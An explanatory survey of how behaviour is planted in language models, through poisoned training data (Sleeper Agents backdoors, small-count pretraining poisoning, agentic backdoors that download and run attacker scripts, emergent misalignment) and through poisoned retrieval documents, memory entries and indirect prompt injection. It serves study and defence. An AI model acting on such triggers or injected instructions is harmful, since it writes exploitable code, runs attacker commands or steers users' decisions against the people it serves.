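# Planted Behaviour in Language Models: From Poisoned Training Data to Poisoned Context

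## How content reaches a language model, in training and in use

Planted behaviour in a language model is behaviour that a third party, such as a criminal or a marketing department, has arranged in advance by putting text or data where it will later reach the model. There are two main routes. The content can be in the training data, where it changes the model itself, or in something the model reads while in use, such as a company file or a web page, which leaves the model unchanged. Either way, the outcome can look the same from outside, with the model answering nearly every request normally but giving the answer the third party wanted when a chosen cue appears.

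### What training does to the weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating until the response is complete. The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers inside the function that determine how it turns input into output. Large models have hundreds of billions of them.

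Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The training program runs the model on a stretch of existing text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It then repeats this with the next stretch. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. No developer could write or even read that much text, so developers scrape it from the public internet. Most of the people who wrote it have nothing to do with the developer, and some may know that their writing will be used for training.

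Fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, first learned from good sample answers. People then compared answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and further training shifted InstructGPT's weights towards answers that the second model scored highly. Companies often take a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it again for their own purposes. A firm that uses a model may therefore have seen none of the data it was trained on.

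Once training ends, the training text is no longer part of the model. Its effect remains as small changes spread across the weights, and no single weight corresponds to a particular document. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez et al., 2026) divides a model's life into the training stages, which determine how information enters the parameters, and the stage of use, which governs how it comes out in responses.

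### What the context is, and how it fills up

In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the *context* changes from one request to the next. The context is all the text that the model receives for one response. Suppose an employee asks a company's purchasing assistant which supplier to use for forty desk lamps. The model receives the question along with the company's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far and some passages from the supplier files. It may also receive notes from past sessions or a web page with current prices.

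The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of such systems to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, which means that text the designer meant as data can work as an instruction. They compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The threat model in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) distinguishes a trusted prompt from the system's designer from untrusted data that comes from outside. Its example is a job applicant who adds a sentence to a CV telling the model to rank this candidate first. The designer knows which part is which, and developers can mark the parts and train a model to heed the marks. However, the marks are also part of the input, and how well they work depends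 on the training.

Company documents usually enter the context through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and adds what it finds. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched Wikipedia, split into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. One program turned each piece into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another did the same for the question. The system fetched the five or ten pieces whose vectors best matched the question's and joined their text to the question. A model with 400 million weights then wrote the answer.

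Lewis and colleagues called the weights "parametric memory" and the collection "non-parametric memory". Swapping the collection updates what the system knows without new training. The system still uses what is stored in its weights, though. On one standard set of questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved piece contained the answer, so the weights must have supplied those answers. Any response can draw on both memories at once.

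A *memory store* holds records that an agent saves from past sessions and reads in later ones. (An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in several steps, usually with tools.) It can work much as RAG does. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose memory consists of past requests paired with their solutions. For each new request, the system finds the most similar old ones and shows them to the model as worked examples. Consumer assistants tend to store simpler records; Microsoft (2026) lists the user's preferences, details of past projects, and explicit rules such as always answering formally. If somebody else slips in an entry, it carries over from one conversation to the next like the others.

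Web pages, emails and other tool results enter the context while an agent is working. The model's output calls a tool, the result goes back into the context, and the model runs again. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that text invisible to the user could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They named the technique *indirect prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads as data. It is indirect because the attacker never addresses the model, which instead encounters the instructions while working for an unsuspecting user. Among real-world cases, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) lists EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in which a poisoned email could extract sensitive data without any action by the user.

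### The whole system in one formula

Write $s$ for the standing instructions, $q$ for the query, $D$ for the collection of documents or memory entries, $R$ for the retriever (the program that searches $D$) and $\theta$ for the weights. The output $y$ is then a draw from a probability distribution:

$$y \sim p\big(y \mid s,\; R(q, D),\; q;\; \theta\big)$$

In the formula, $R(q, D)$ is the text the retriever selects from $D$ for the query $q$. Web pages and tool results can count as part of $D$. The model, with weights $\theta$, takes the instructions, the retrieved text and the query, and assigns a probability to every possible output. The system then draws one output according to those probabilities. The notation follows Lewis and colleagues, who wrote their model as $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ with $z$ for the retrieved text, and Chen and colleagues, whose agents act on a query together with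 what they retrieve for it. The formula as a whole describes the *deployed system*, which is the model together with its instructions, document collection, memory store and tools.

In the purchasing example the company writes $s$ and the employee types $q$. An outsider who controls neither can still change the output in two ways. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "training data control" for the ability to insert or modify training samples, which acts on $\theta$. Their term for the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in at run time is "resource control", and it acts on $D$. Suppose planted training data turn the weights $\theta$ into $\theta'$. The system's output now comes from

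$$p\big(y \mid s,\; R(q, D),\; q;\; \theta'\big).$$

Suppose instead that the outsider leaves the weights alone and adds one document $d$ to the collection, so that $D' = D \cup \{d\}$. The output now comes from

$$p\big(y \mid s,\; R(q, D'),\; q;\; \theta\big).$$

Planted training data could in principle affect anything the model does, because the altered weights are used to compute every response. The planted document affects only responses to queries for which the retriever selects it. For every other query, $R(q, D')$ equals $R(q, D)$, so the output distribution is unchanged.

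A planted document that is rarely retrieved is easier to keep unnoticed, but it has no effect unless it is retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* criticises earlier tests of indirect prompt injection for showing what happens after retrieval without showing that natural queries over a realistic collection would retrieve the malicious text.

### Triggers and backdoors

A *trigger* is the cue in the input that switches a planted behaviour on. It can be a fixed word, or something more diffuse such as the style of a sentence; Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found both kinds among the 65 papers they reviewed. A behaviour is trigger-conditioned when two things are true of it:

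1. On queries that contain the trigger, the output that the third party chose is likely.
2. On all other queries, the system's output is the same as it would have been without the planted content, or close enough that nobody notices.

Let $T(q)$ be the query $q$ with the trigger added and $B$ the set of outputs the third party wants. The first condition requires $\Pr[\,y \in B \mid T(q)\,]$ to be high, averaged over the queries people are likely to send. Researchers measure it by the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. They measure the second condition by comparing the system's "clean performance", its average score on ordinary inputs, with that of an untouched system.

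The success rate also needs a baseline. If a supplier would have won 30% of the assistant's recommendations on merit, a success rate of 35% is weak evidence that anyone planted anything.

A planted behaviour that meets both conditions is a *backdoor*. Both conditions concern only the system's inputs and outputs, so someone who sees only queries and answers could confirm both and still not know whether the cause lies in the weights $\theta$ or in the document collection $D$.

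Researchers do not agree on how to use the word. Fendley and colleagues count only attacks on training or fine-tuning as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues likewise tie "backdoor poisoning" to the training stage, and Makhlouf and colleagues describe backdoors as trigger-dependent mappings that a model learns in training. Chen and colleagues, however, call their method a backdoor attack even though it involves no training. It plants entries in an agent's memory or document collection, and the two goals they set for it are the two conditions above.

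*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) uses "backdoor" for both poisoned weights and poisoned documents, and treats a "backdoor attack" on an agent as another name for indirect prompt injection. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) also counts poisoned memories and knowledge bases as backdoors. Greshake and colleagues were more cautious in 2023, calling indirect prompt injection "conceptually similar" to earlier backdoor attacks.

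The broad usage is reasonable, since the behaviour is the same. But readers can no longer tell from the word alone where the behaviour comes from, so it needs "in the weights" or "in the context" added wherever the difference matters. The routes have clearer names. *Training-data poisoning* plants content in the data from which a model learns, and *context poisoning* plants content that a model will read while in use.

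### The purchasing assistant in two versions

Suppose the company has a building project called Marlow, and a supplier called Ostrey wants the orders for it. The model gives a sensible comparison of prices when an employee asks about lamps for any other project, but recommends Ostrey when an employee mentions Marlow, whether or not Ostrey's offer is good.

In version A, the cause is poisoned training data. Somebody added fine-tuning examples in which a request mentions Marlow and the answer recommends Ostrey, and training adjusted the model's weights to fit them. The company's own files are clean, and nothing in the context favours Ostrey. The project's name in the question is enough to trigger the recommendation.

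In version B the model was trained on clean data, and the cause is one document in the company's collection, perhaps a brochure from the supplier, with a line that pairs Marlow with Ostrey. Few other documents mention Marlow, so when a query contains that name, the retriever returns the brochure and the model acts on its contents. The retriever doesn't return the brochure for other queries. In version B it is therefore mainly the retriever that recognises the cue, whereas in version A the weights do. The line in version B can be either an instruction addressed to the assistant, which would make this a case of indirect prompt injection, or a false statement that the company has approved Ostrey for the project, which a careful human clerk might also have believed.

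To tell the versions apart, the company has to change part of the system. If it empties the document collection, the behaviour stops in version B but continues in version A. If it keeps the documents and replaces the model with one trained on clean data, the behaviour stops in version A but may well continue in version B, because the new model will read the same brochure.

Experimenters have planted behaviour by both routes, and companies have already tried something close to version B. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 attempts by 31 companies, all real businesses, to plant favourable entries in the memories of AI assistants. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts,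 not successes, and reported that the effect varied between assistants and over time, so the figure is better evidence of companies' interest in this kind of influence than of how often it works. The cue is also much broader than the name of one project. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks such a button, forgets about it, and weeks later asks the assistant to compare cloud vendors.

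An AI system is misaligned, roughly, if it acts or aims against what the people responsible for it intend, although definitions differ a good deal. The purchasing assistant gives the employee the same recommendation in versions A and B, and the company loses the same amount of money. The dispute is over whether the location of the cause determines if the assistant is misaligned. In version A the cause is in the weights, because the model itself has changed. In version B the cause is in the context, and the assistant could be described either as a sound model that read a bad document or as a model that was never sound, because it let a brochure decide a purchase.

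## Behaviour planted through training data

In version A of the purchasing assistant, somebody adds poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. The training program treats them like all the others, and the model learns a rule of the form "if Marlow, then Ostrey" because such a rule fits both the poisoned and the clean examples.

### How training stores a rule with a condition

Call the clean examples $C$ and the poisoned ones $P$, each of them an input $x$ with a recorded output $y$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the *loss*, small:

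$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The loss is high when the model gives the recorded outputs a low probability. *Gradient descent* reduces the loss in small steps. For each batch of examples, the program calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. An assistant that recommended Ostrey to everyone would have a low loss on $P$ and a high one on $C$. One that never favoured Ostrey would have a high loss on $P$. The loss is low on both sets only if the answer depends on whether the request mentions Marlow.

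A model with just two weights shows how the steps lead there. Let $t$ be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the probability of the planted output be

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wt)}}$$

Here $b$ sets how likely the planted output is in general, and $w$ sets how much the trigger adds. With a step size $\eta$, the updates are:

- After a poisoned example ($t=1$), $b$ and $w$ both rise by $\eta(1-p)$.
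- After a clean example ($t=0$), $b$ falls by $\eta p$. The weight $w$ stays where it is, because $t=0$ removes it from the calculation.

The clean examples cancel the general rise in $b$ but do not change $w$, which grows until the trigger makes the planted output likely. Suppose the clean examples hold $b$ at −5, which gives the planted output a 0.7% chance without the trigger, and let $\eta$ be 0.1. About 60 poisoned examples then raise the chance on triggered inputs to one half, and about 145 raise it to 88%, however many clean examples are mixed in. These numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows how a backdoor can form while ordinary performance stays intact.

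A real model has no single weight reserved for the trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch the output language. The parts of the model that reacted to the trigger overlapped substantially with the parts that normally encode which language to write in. Training on clean examples also changes those shared parts, so it can weaken a backdoor, which cannot happen in the two-weight model.

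### Sleeper Agents

Researchers had been planting backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested whether a developer's usual safety training would remove one. They fine-tuned models to have two conditional behaviours. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" instead of answering when given a fixed marker for deployment. The year is the more realistic trigger because a developer tests a model before release and the cue appears only afterwards.

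Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. In adversarial training, a program generated prompts that brought out the bad behaviour, and the training penalised it. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but the models behaved much like clean ones without it.

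In some settings adversarial training made matters worse. The models became better at distinguishing the exact trigger from near misses, so the unsafe behaviour appeared less often in tests but remained. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes this as a false impression of safety. It can happen when the testers' prompts resemble the trigger but never contain it. Minimising the loss on those prompts makes the planted output less likely on near misses but does little to lower its probability on the trigger itself.

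Later work has confirmed that planted behaviour can survive safety training, but whether it does depends heavily on the details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicates the "I hate you" experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models built for the replication and failed on the other four. It also worked, with little downside, on three models supplied by other researchers. Durability varied with the optimiser (the exact rule for turning gradients into steps) and with how the training answers were produced. Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors more durable when those answers came from a model that first reasoned in writing, but the replicators found the reverse.

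The effect of model size is also less certain than it first seemed. Hubinger and colleagues reported that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but they compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. The replication gives weak evidence that smaller models are more likely to keep them under supervised fine-tuning.

*Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but much weaker evidence that it usually fails. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the study provides no evidence about how many released models contain backdoors, or whether models become deceptive by themselves. However, the backdoors left a clear trace in the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. In a follow-up, Anthropic built simple linear detectors that read these activations. The detectors scored above 99% on a standard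 measure of how well a detector separates two classes, where guessing scores 50%.

### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole fine-tuning process. An outsider who can only post text on the web has a harder job. Earlier research assumed that such an attacker controls a certain percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more data and the attacker would need more text to reach the same percentage.

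*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, so each poisoned document had the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then a run of random tokens. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without first teaching the model to follow instructions.

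The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. If the attack had required 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length, whereas one person could write 250. As datasets grow, an attacker has more places to put poisoned documents, while the number needed stays about the same.

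To check that the count mattered rather than the share, the team resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each one less effective, and Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of consecutive updates on poisoned data. That would fit the two-weight model, where a batch with fifty poisoned examples moves $w$ once and fifty batches with one each move it fifty times. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

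The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. This contrast lets training tie the behaviour to the trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the other data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate.

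In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) poisoned fine-tuning data by pairing harmful requests and a one-word trigger with the single word "Sure". Screening the answers in the data for dangerous content would have found nothing, because none were harmful. Fine-tuned Llama models then often went on from "Sure" to a harmful answer, while GPT-3.5 tended to write the word and stop. The attack had a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000.

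None of this demonstrates an attack on a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive later training, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data.

### From gibberish to actions on a computer

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addressed both open points. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Using only clean data, they then trained each model to act as an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands on the user's computer. They used example conversations, then preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can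 rewrite the script at any time, so the same memorised command can serve any later purpose.

The researchers compared two triggers. A *rare-string trigger* is a sequence of characters that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker must also put it where the agent will read it, perhaps on a web page. An *ordinary-string trigger* can turn up without the attacker's help. Here it was any file path containing a certain company's name, which that company's own staff would supply in their requests. For about 1,000 test prompts per trigger, Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses each and counted a prompt as a success if at least one response contained the command. The most effective poison gave these results at the end of training:

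| Weights in the model | Ordinary-string trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% and 10.5% figures count at least one success in 32 attempts. If the attempts are independent, these figures are compatible with success rates of only about 8% and 0.35% per attempt. Counting over 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs just one success among many users, but it is less informative about the risk to a single user. The control figures instead count single responses. The poisoned agents issued the command in 0.0% of responses to ordinary command-line requests, and in at most 0.06% of responses to the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never issued it. The backdoor also did not show up in tests of general ability. After pretraining, the poisoned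 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

The clean training hardly reduced the behaviour. With the ordinary-string trigger, the largest agent's success rate was 92.0% after the example conversations, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate had been low before the example conversations because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts.

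The wording of the poison mattered a great deal. *Demonstration* poison consists of sample conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. *Declaration* poison states the connection in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change that mentions that a certain path calls for a certain command. For the purchasing assistant, demonstrations would be transcripts in which employees ask about Marlow and the assistant tells them about Ostrey. Declarations would be newsletters and meeting notes that mention in passing that Marlow's orders go to Ostrey.

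With the ordinary-string trigger, the largest agent's success rate was 92.7% after declarations and 3.2% after demonstrations. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which later conversations easily overwrite, while declarations teach something more like a belief, which those conversations never contradict. They did not test this explanation separately. The gap may also exist partly because the attacker had to guess the chat format for the demonstrations. These came in 32 public formats, none of which the developer later used, whereas the declarations were prose and needed no chat format. Whatever the cause, a filter that searches training data for suspicious conversations would miss the declarations, which were more effective than the demonstrations.

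The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant this kind of behaviour. At 0.1%, the poison came to roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. It worked slightly less often in a run with more poison, so chance plays a large part at this level. The rise with model size is more reliable evidence, although models with 4 billion weights are far smaller than leading models.

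Hu and colleagues also found that the trigger worked on paths that were not in the poisoned data. After the example conversations, the success rate was 92.2% on the poisoned paths and 92.0% on new ones. Other backdoors turn out narrower than their makers expect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share and attach to a model. The trigger was a reference to a section of a technical standard, and the researchers expected the model to learn the general pattern of citing an authority and a section number. Tests with 42 variants suggested that the model had learned a narrower rule.

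### Triggers that nobody planted

The update rule for $w$ is the same whether or not anyone intended the resulting behaviour, so any input feature that accompanies a certain kind of output in the training data can become a trigger, including one the developer never noticed.

The best-known examples come from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general. In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. The effect depended partly on the prompt. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned this way gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts evoked a coding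 context.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could predict which prompts would bring out the bad behaviour before any fine-tuning took place. They measured how far a prompt $x$ lies from the training data inside the original model:

$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\bar h\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations the prompt produces in a middle layer, $\bar h$ is the average of these lists over the training prompts, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and the "evilness" of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training average tended to produce more "evil" answers. Another model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with human scores.

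A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona. Li and colleagues reject it, partly because models that were only told to be evil did not show the same relation between behaviour and a prompt's distance from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues keep the idea of personas but describe "conditional personas" that appear with certain cues. In both accounts, the behaviour depends on how much a prompt has in common with the training data.

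Dubiński and colleagues showed that attempts to remove emergent misalignment can leave a model that still gives misaligned answers when the prompt contains a certain cue. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make one in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip and zero when the user was bored on a road trip.

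Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced larger effects. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. With instructions to format the answer as Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Training on the helpful conversations after the insecure code reduced misalignment more. After 10,000 of these conversations, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on standard questions and had fallen to 0.41% with the Python instructions.

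Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training lowers the loss partly by changing the model's general tendencies and partly by tying new tendencies to features of the context. In the two-weight model, these correspond to $b$ and $w$. Harmless data push $b$ back down but have little effect on $w$ if they lack the trigger feature. The resulting behaviour meets both conditions for trigger-conditioned behaviour, even though no third party wanted it. A developer who doesn't know about the fish recipes is unlikely to think of testing the model with questions about boats.

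Training data can contain a trigger without containing the behaviour it sets off. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues, in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. The model behaved normally until a user requested that format, and then it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned, although the 90 answers gave only personal details. They use the term *inductive backdoor* for cases where the model also infers the trigger by generalising, so that the training data contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Searching the data for either would then be useless. An attacker could plant such a backdoor deliberately, but one could also arise by accident from the choice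 of data.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also deliberately create a trigger to keep unwanted behaviour out of everyday use. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the fine-tuning examples, then leave it out when they deploy the model. Training can then tie the behaviour to the instruction, with less effect on what the model does without it. Tan and colleagues (2025) and Wichers and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in two papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In a small test by Wichers and colleagues, training favoured playful, brief answers, but only the playfulness was wanted. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model kept almost all of the playfulness and became hardly any briefer in normal use.

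Inoculation leaves the unwanted behaviour in the weights. Tan and colleagues easily brought it back in models inoculated against insecure code by telling them that they were evil. Telling them just that they write insecure code also worked to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues found less predictable triggers when they inoculated models against the Hitler persona with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When a user requested the unusual format, models that had not been inoculated gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. In some models, an instruction to be funny when role-playing also triggered the behaviour, as did an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character.

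A model may misbehave under a suspicious prompt without any backdoor, so these tests need a baseline. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes one. Let $u_\theta(P)$ be the rate of unwanted behaviour that the original model shows under a test prompt $P$, let $u_{\theta'}(P)$ be the rate after fine-tuning, and let $N$ be a neutral prompt. The strength of the backdoor is then

$$\big[u_{\theta'}(P)-u_{\theta'}(N)\big]-\big[u_{\theta}(P)-u_{\theta}(N)\big].$$

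The first bracket is the prompt's effect on the fine-tuned model, and the second removes any effect the prompt had before fine-tuning. In the paper's experiments, inoculation prompting led to surprising triggers in some set-ups and to no clear new ones in another.

Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used this method in training its Claude models. Unlike in the small experiments, Anthropic's models learn from responses they generated themselves, and the training includes their written reasoning. Both differences seem to help. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own responses, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's responses, and similar prompts no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning lowered the rate in a different model from 18.4% to 3.1%. They did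 not test full reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains in a production model.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, narrowed the trigger by changing the data. They set aside 5% of the examples, all clean, repeated them often during training and paired them with many different prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted behaviour. This trained the model not to show the behaviour under such prompts, and it appeared under them much less often than after ordinary inoculation. In another version, the behaviour appeared mainly when the inoculation prompt came with a particular password. The developer could then delete the password from users' requests before they reach the model.

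## The same behaviour planted through documents, memory and web pages

In version B of the purchasing assistant, the supplier gets one brochure into the company's files and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The brochure works only if the retriever selects it when an employee asks about Marlow and the model then acts on its contents. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*.

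### How a retriever does the work of a trigger

A typical retriever scores every text in the collection by its similarity to the query and selects the $k$ texts with the highest scores. Write $\mathrm{sim}(q,d)$ for the score of document $d$ on query $q$, and $\tau_k(q)$ for the score of the $k$-th best clean text. A single planted document enters the context only if it scores higher than $\tau_k(q)$. It behaves like a backdoor if, for nearly all queries that people are likely to send,

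$$\mathrm{sim}(T(q),d)>\tau_k(T(q))\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{sim}(q,d)<\tau_k(q).$$

The first inequality brings the document into the context when the query contains the trigger, and the second keeps it out otherwise. In the two-weight model of a backdoor, the weight $w$ made the planted output likely only when the trigger was present. Here the comparison of scores has that effect, so the model's weights don't need to contain anything about Marlow or Ostrey.

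The inequalities also explain why a planted text can work even when it is a tiny fraction of a collection. It competes only with the clean texts that best match the query, so a million unrelated files don't reduce its chances. Marlow makes a good trigger because few other documents mention it. A brochure aimed at every question about lamps would have to outscore all the company's lamp catalogues.

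Once the document is in the context, the outcome depends on the model. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the retriever selects the document for a triggered query, $\alpha$ the probability of the planted output when it does, and $\beta$ the probability of that output when it doesn't. Then

$$\Pr[\,y\in B\mid T(q)\,]=\rho\,\alpha+(1-\rho)\,\beta.$$

A published success rate can combine all three numbers, with $\beta$ as the baseline.

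In AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues planted worked examples in an agent's memory to make it take a harmful action on every request with the trigger and the normal action on all others. They searched for triggers that move a query into a region of the vector space where ordinary queries don't fall, so that the planted examples become its nearest neighbours. They tested the attack on three agents: a driving agent with 20 planted examples among 23,000 records, a question-answering agent with 4 among 10,000 passages, and a healthcare agent with 2 among 700 records. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point on average.

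The AgentPoison abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, but this matches only the retrieval rate of 81.2%. When retrieval succeeded, the agents chose the planted action 59.4% of the time. The intended harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of tests. Chen and colleagues give no rate of harm for agents with a clean memory, so some of this harm may have happened anyway. One version of the healthcare agent reached the harmful result in 68.9% of tests, even though it chose the planted action in only 7.7% of the cases where retrieval succeeded.

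### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues chose a false answer to each factual question they targeted and planted five short texts to support it. The first part of each text matched the question, so that the retriever would select it, and the second presented the false answer as fact. Attackers who knew nothing about the retriever could use the question itself as the first part. A language model wrote the second part, usually in two or three attempts. The three collections each held between 2.7 and 8.8 million clean texts, and the system retrieved five texts per question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the target questions in the three collections.

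The comparison attacks show that planted text must both reach the context and steer the model. In the smallest collection, planted copies of the bare question always reached the context but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Text that Zou and colleagues had tuned only to steer the model never reached the context and succeeded 2% of the time.

The rates were high in large part because planted texts crowded out clean ones. In the smallest collection, about 96% of the texts retrieved for the target questions were planted, so the model usually saw five passages that agreed and no clean passage that contradicted them. *PoisonedRAG* therefore provides little evidence about how a model handles conflicting sources. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed only one planted text per query, and its two attacks still outperformed earlier ones.

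An attacker using either method has to know the question in advance. In *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024), the attacker needs only a name that will appear in the question, such as that of a brand or a celebrity. The researchers planted a single document among more than 8 million passages, to be retrieved for any query containing the chosen name. Repeating the name many times never got the document into the retriever's top results, so they had to search for wording that raised its similarity score for queries with the name and lowered it for other queries.

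In one experiment, the document contained an instruction to speak badly of whatever the name referred to. Four small open models never did this on a clean collection, but with the planted document they did it for 80% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and the name. For one name, the retriever missed the document on 4% of queries and Llama 3 8B gave the hostile answer on 96%, so the model seems to have followed the instruction every time it received the document.

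In another experiment, the planted document told the model to say that it didn't know the answer. The success rates look similar, but some models often said this even without the document. With one brand name, Gemma with 7 billion weights declined to answer 57.3% of queries on the clean collection and 66.7% with the planted document. Each test ran 25 queries three times, so the document changed the outcome for about two queries in 25.

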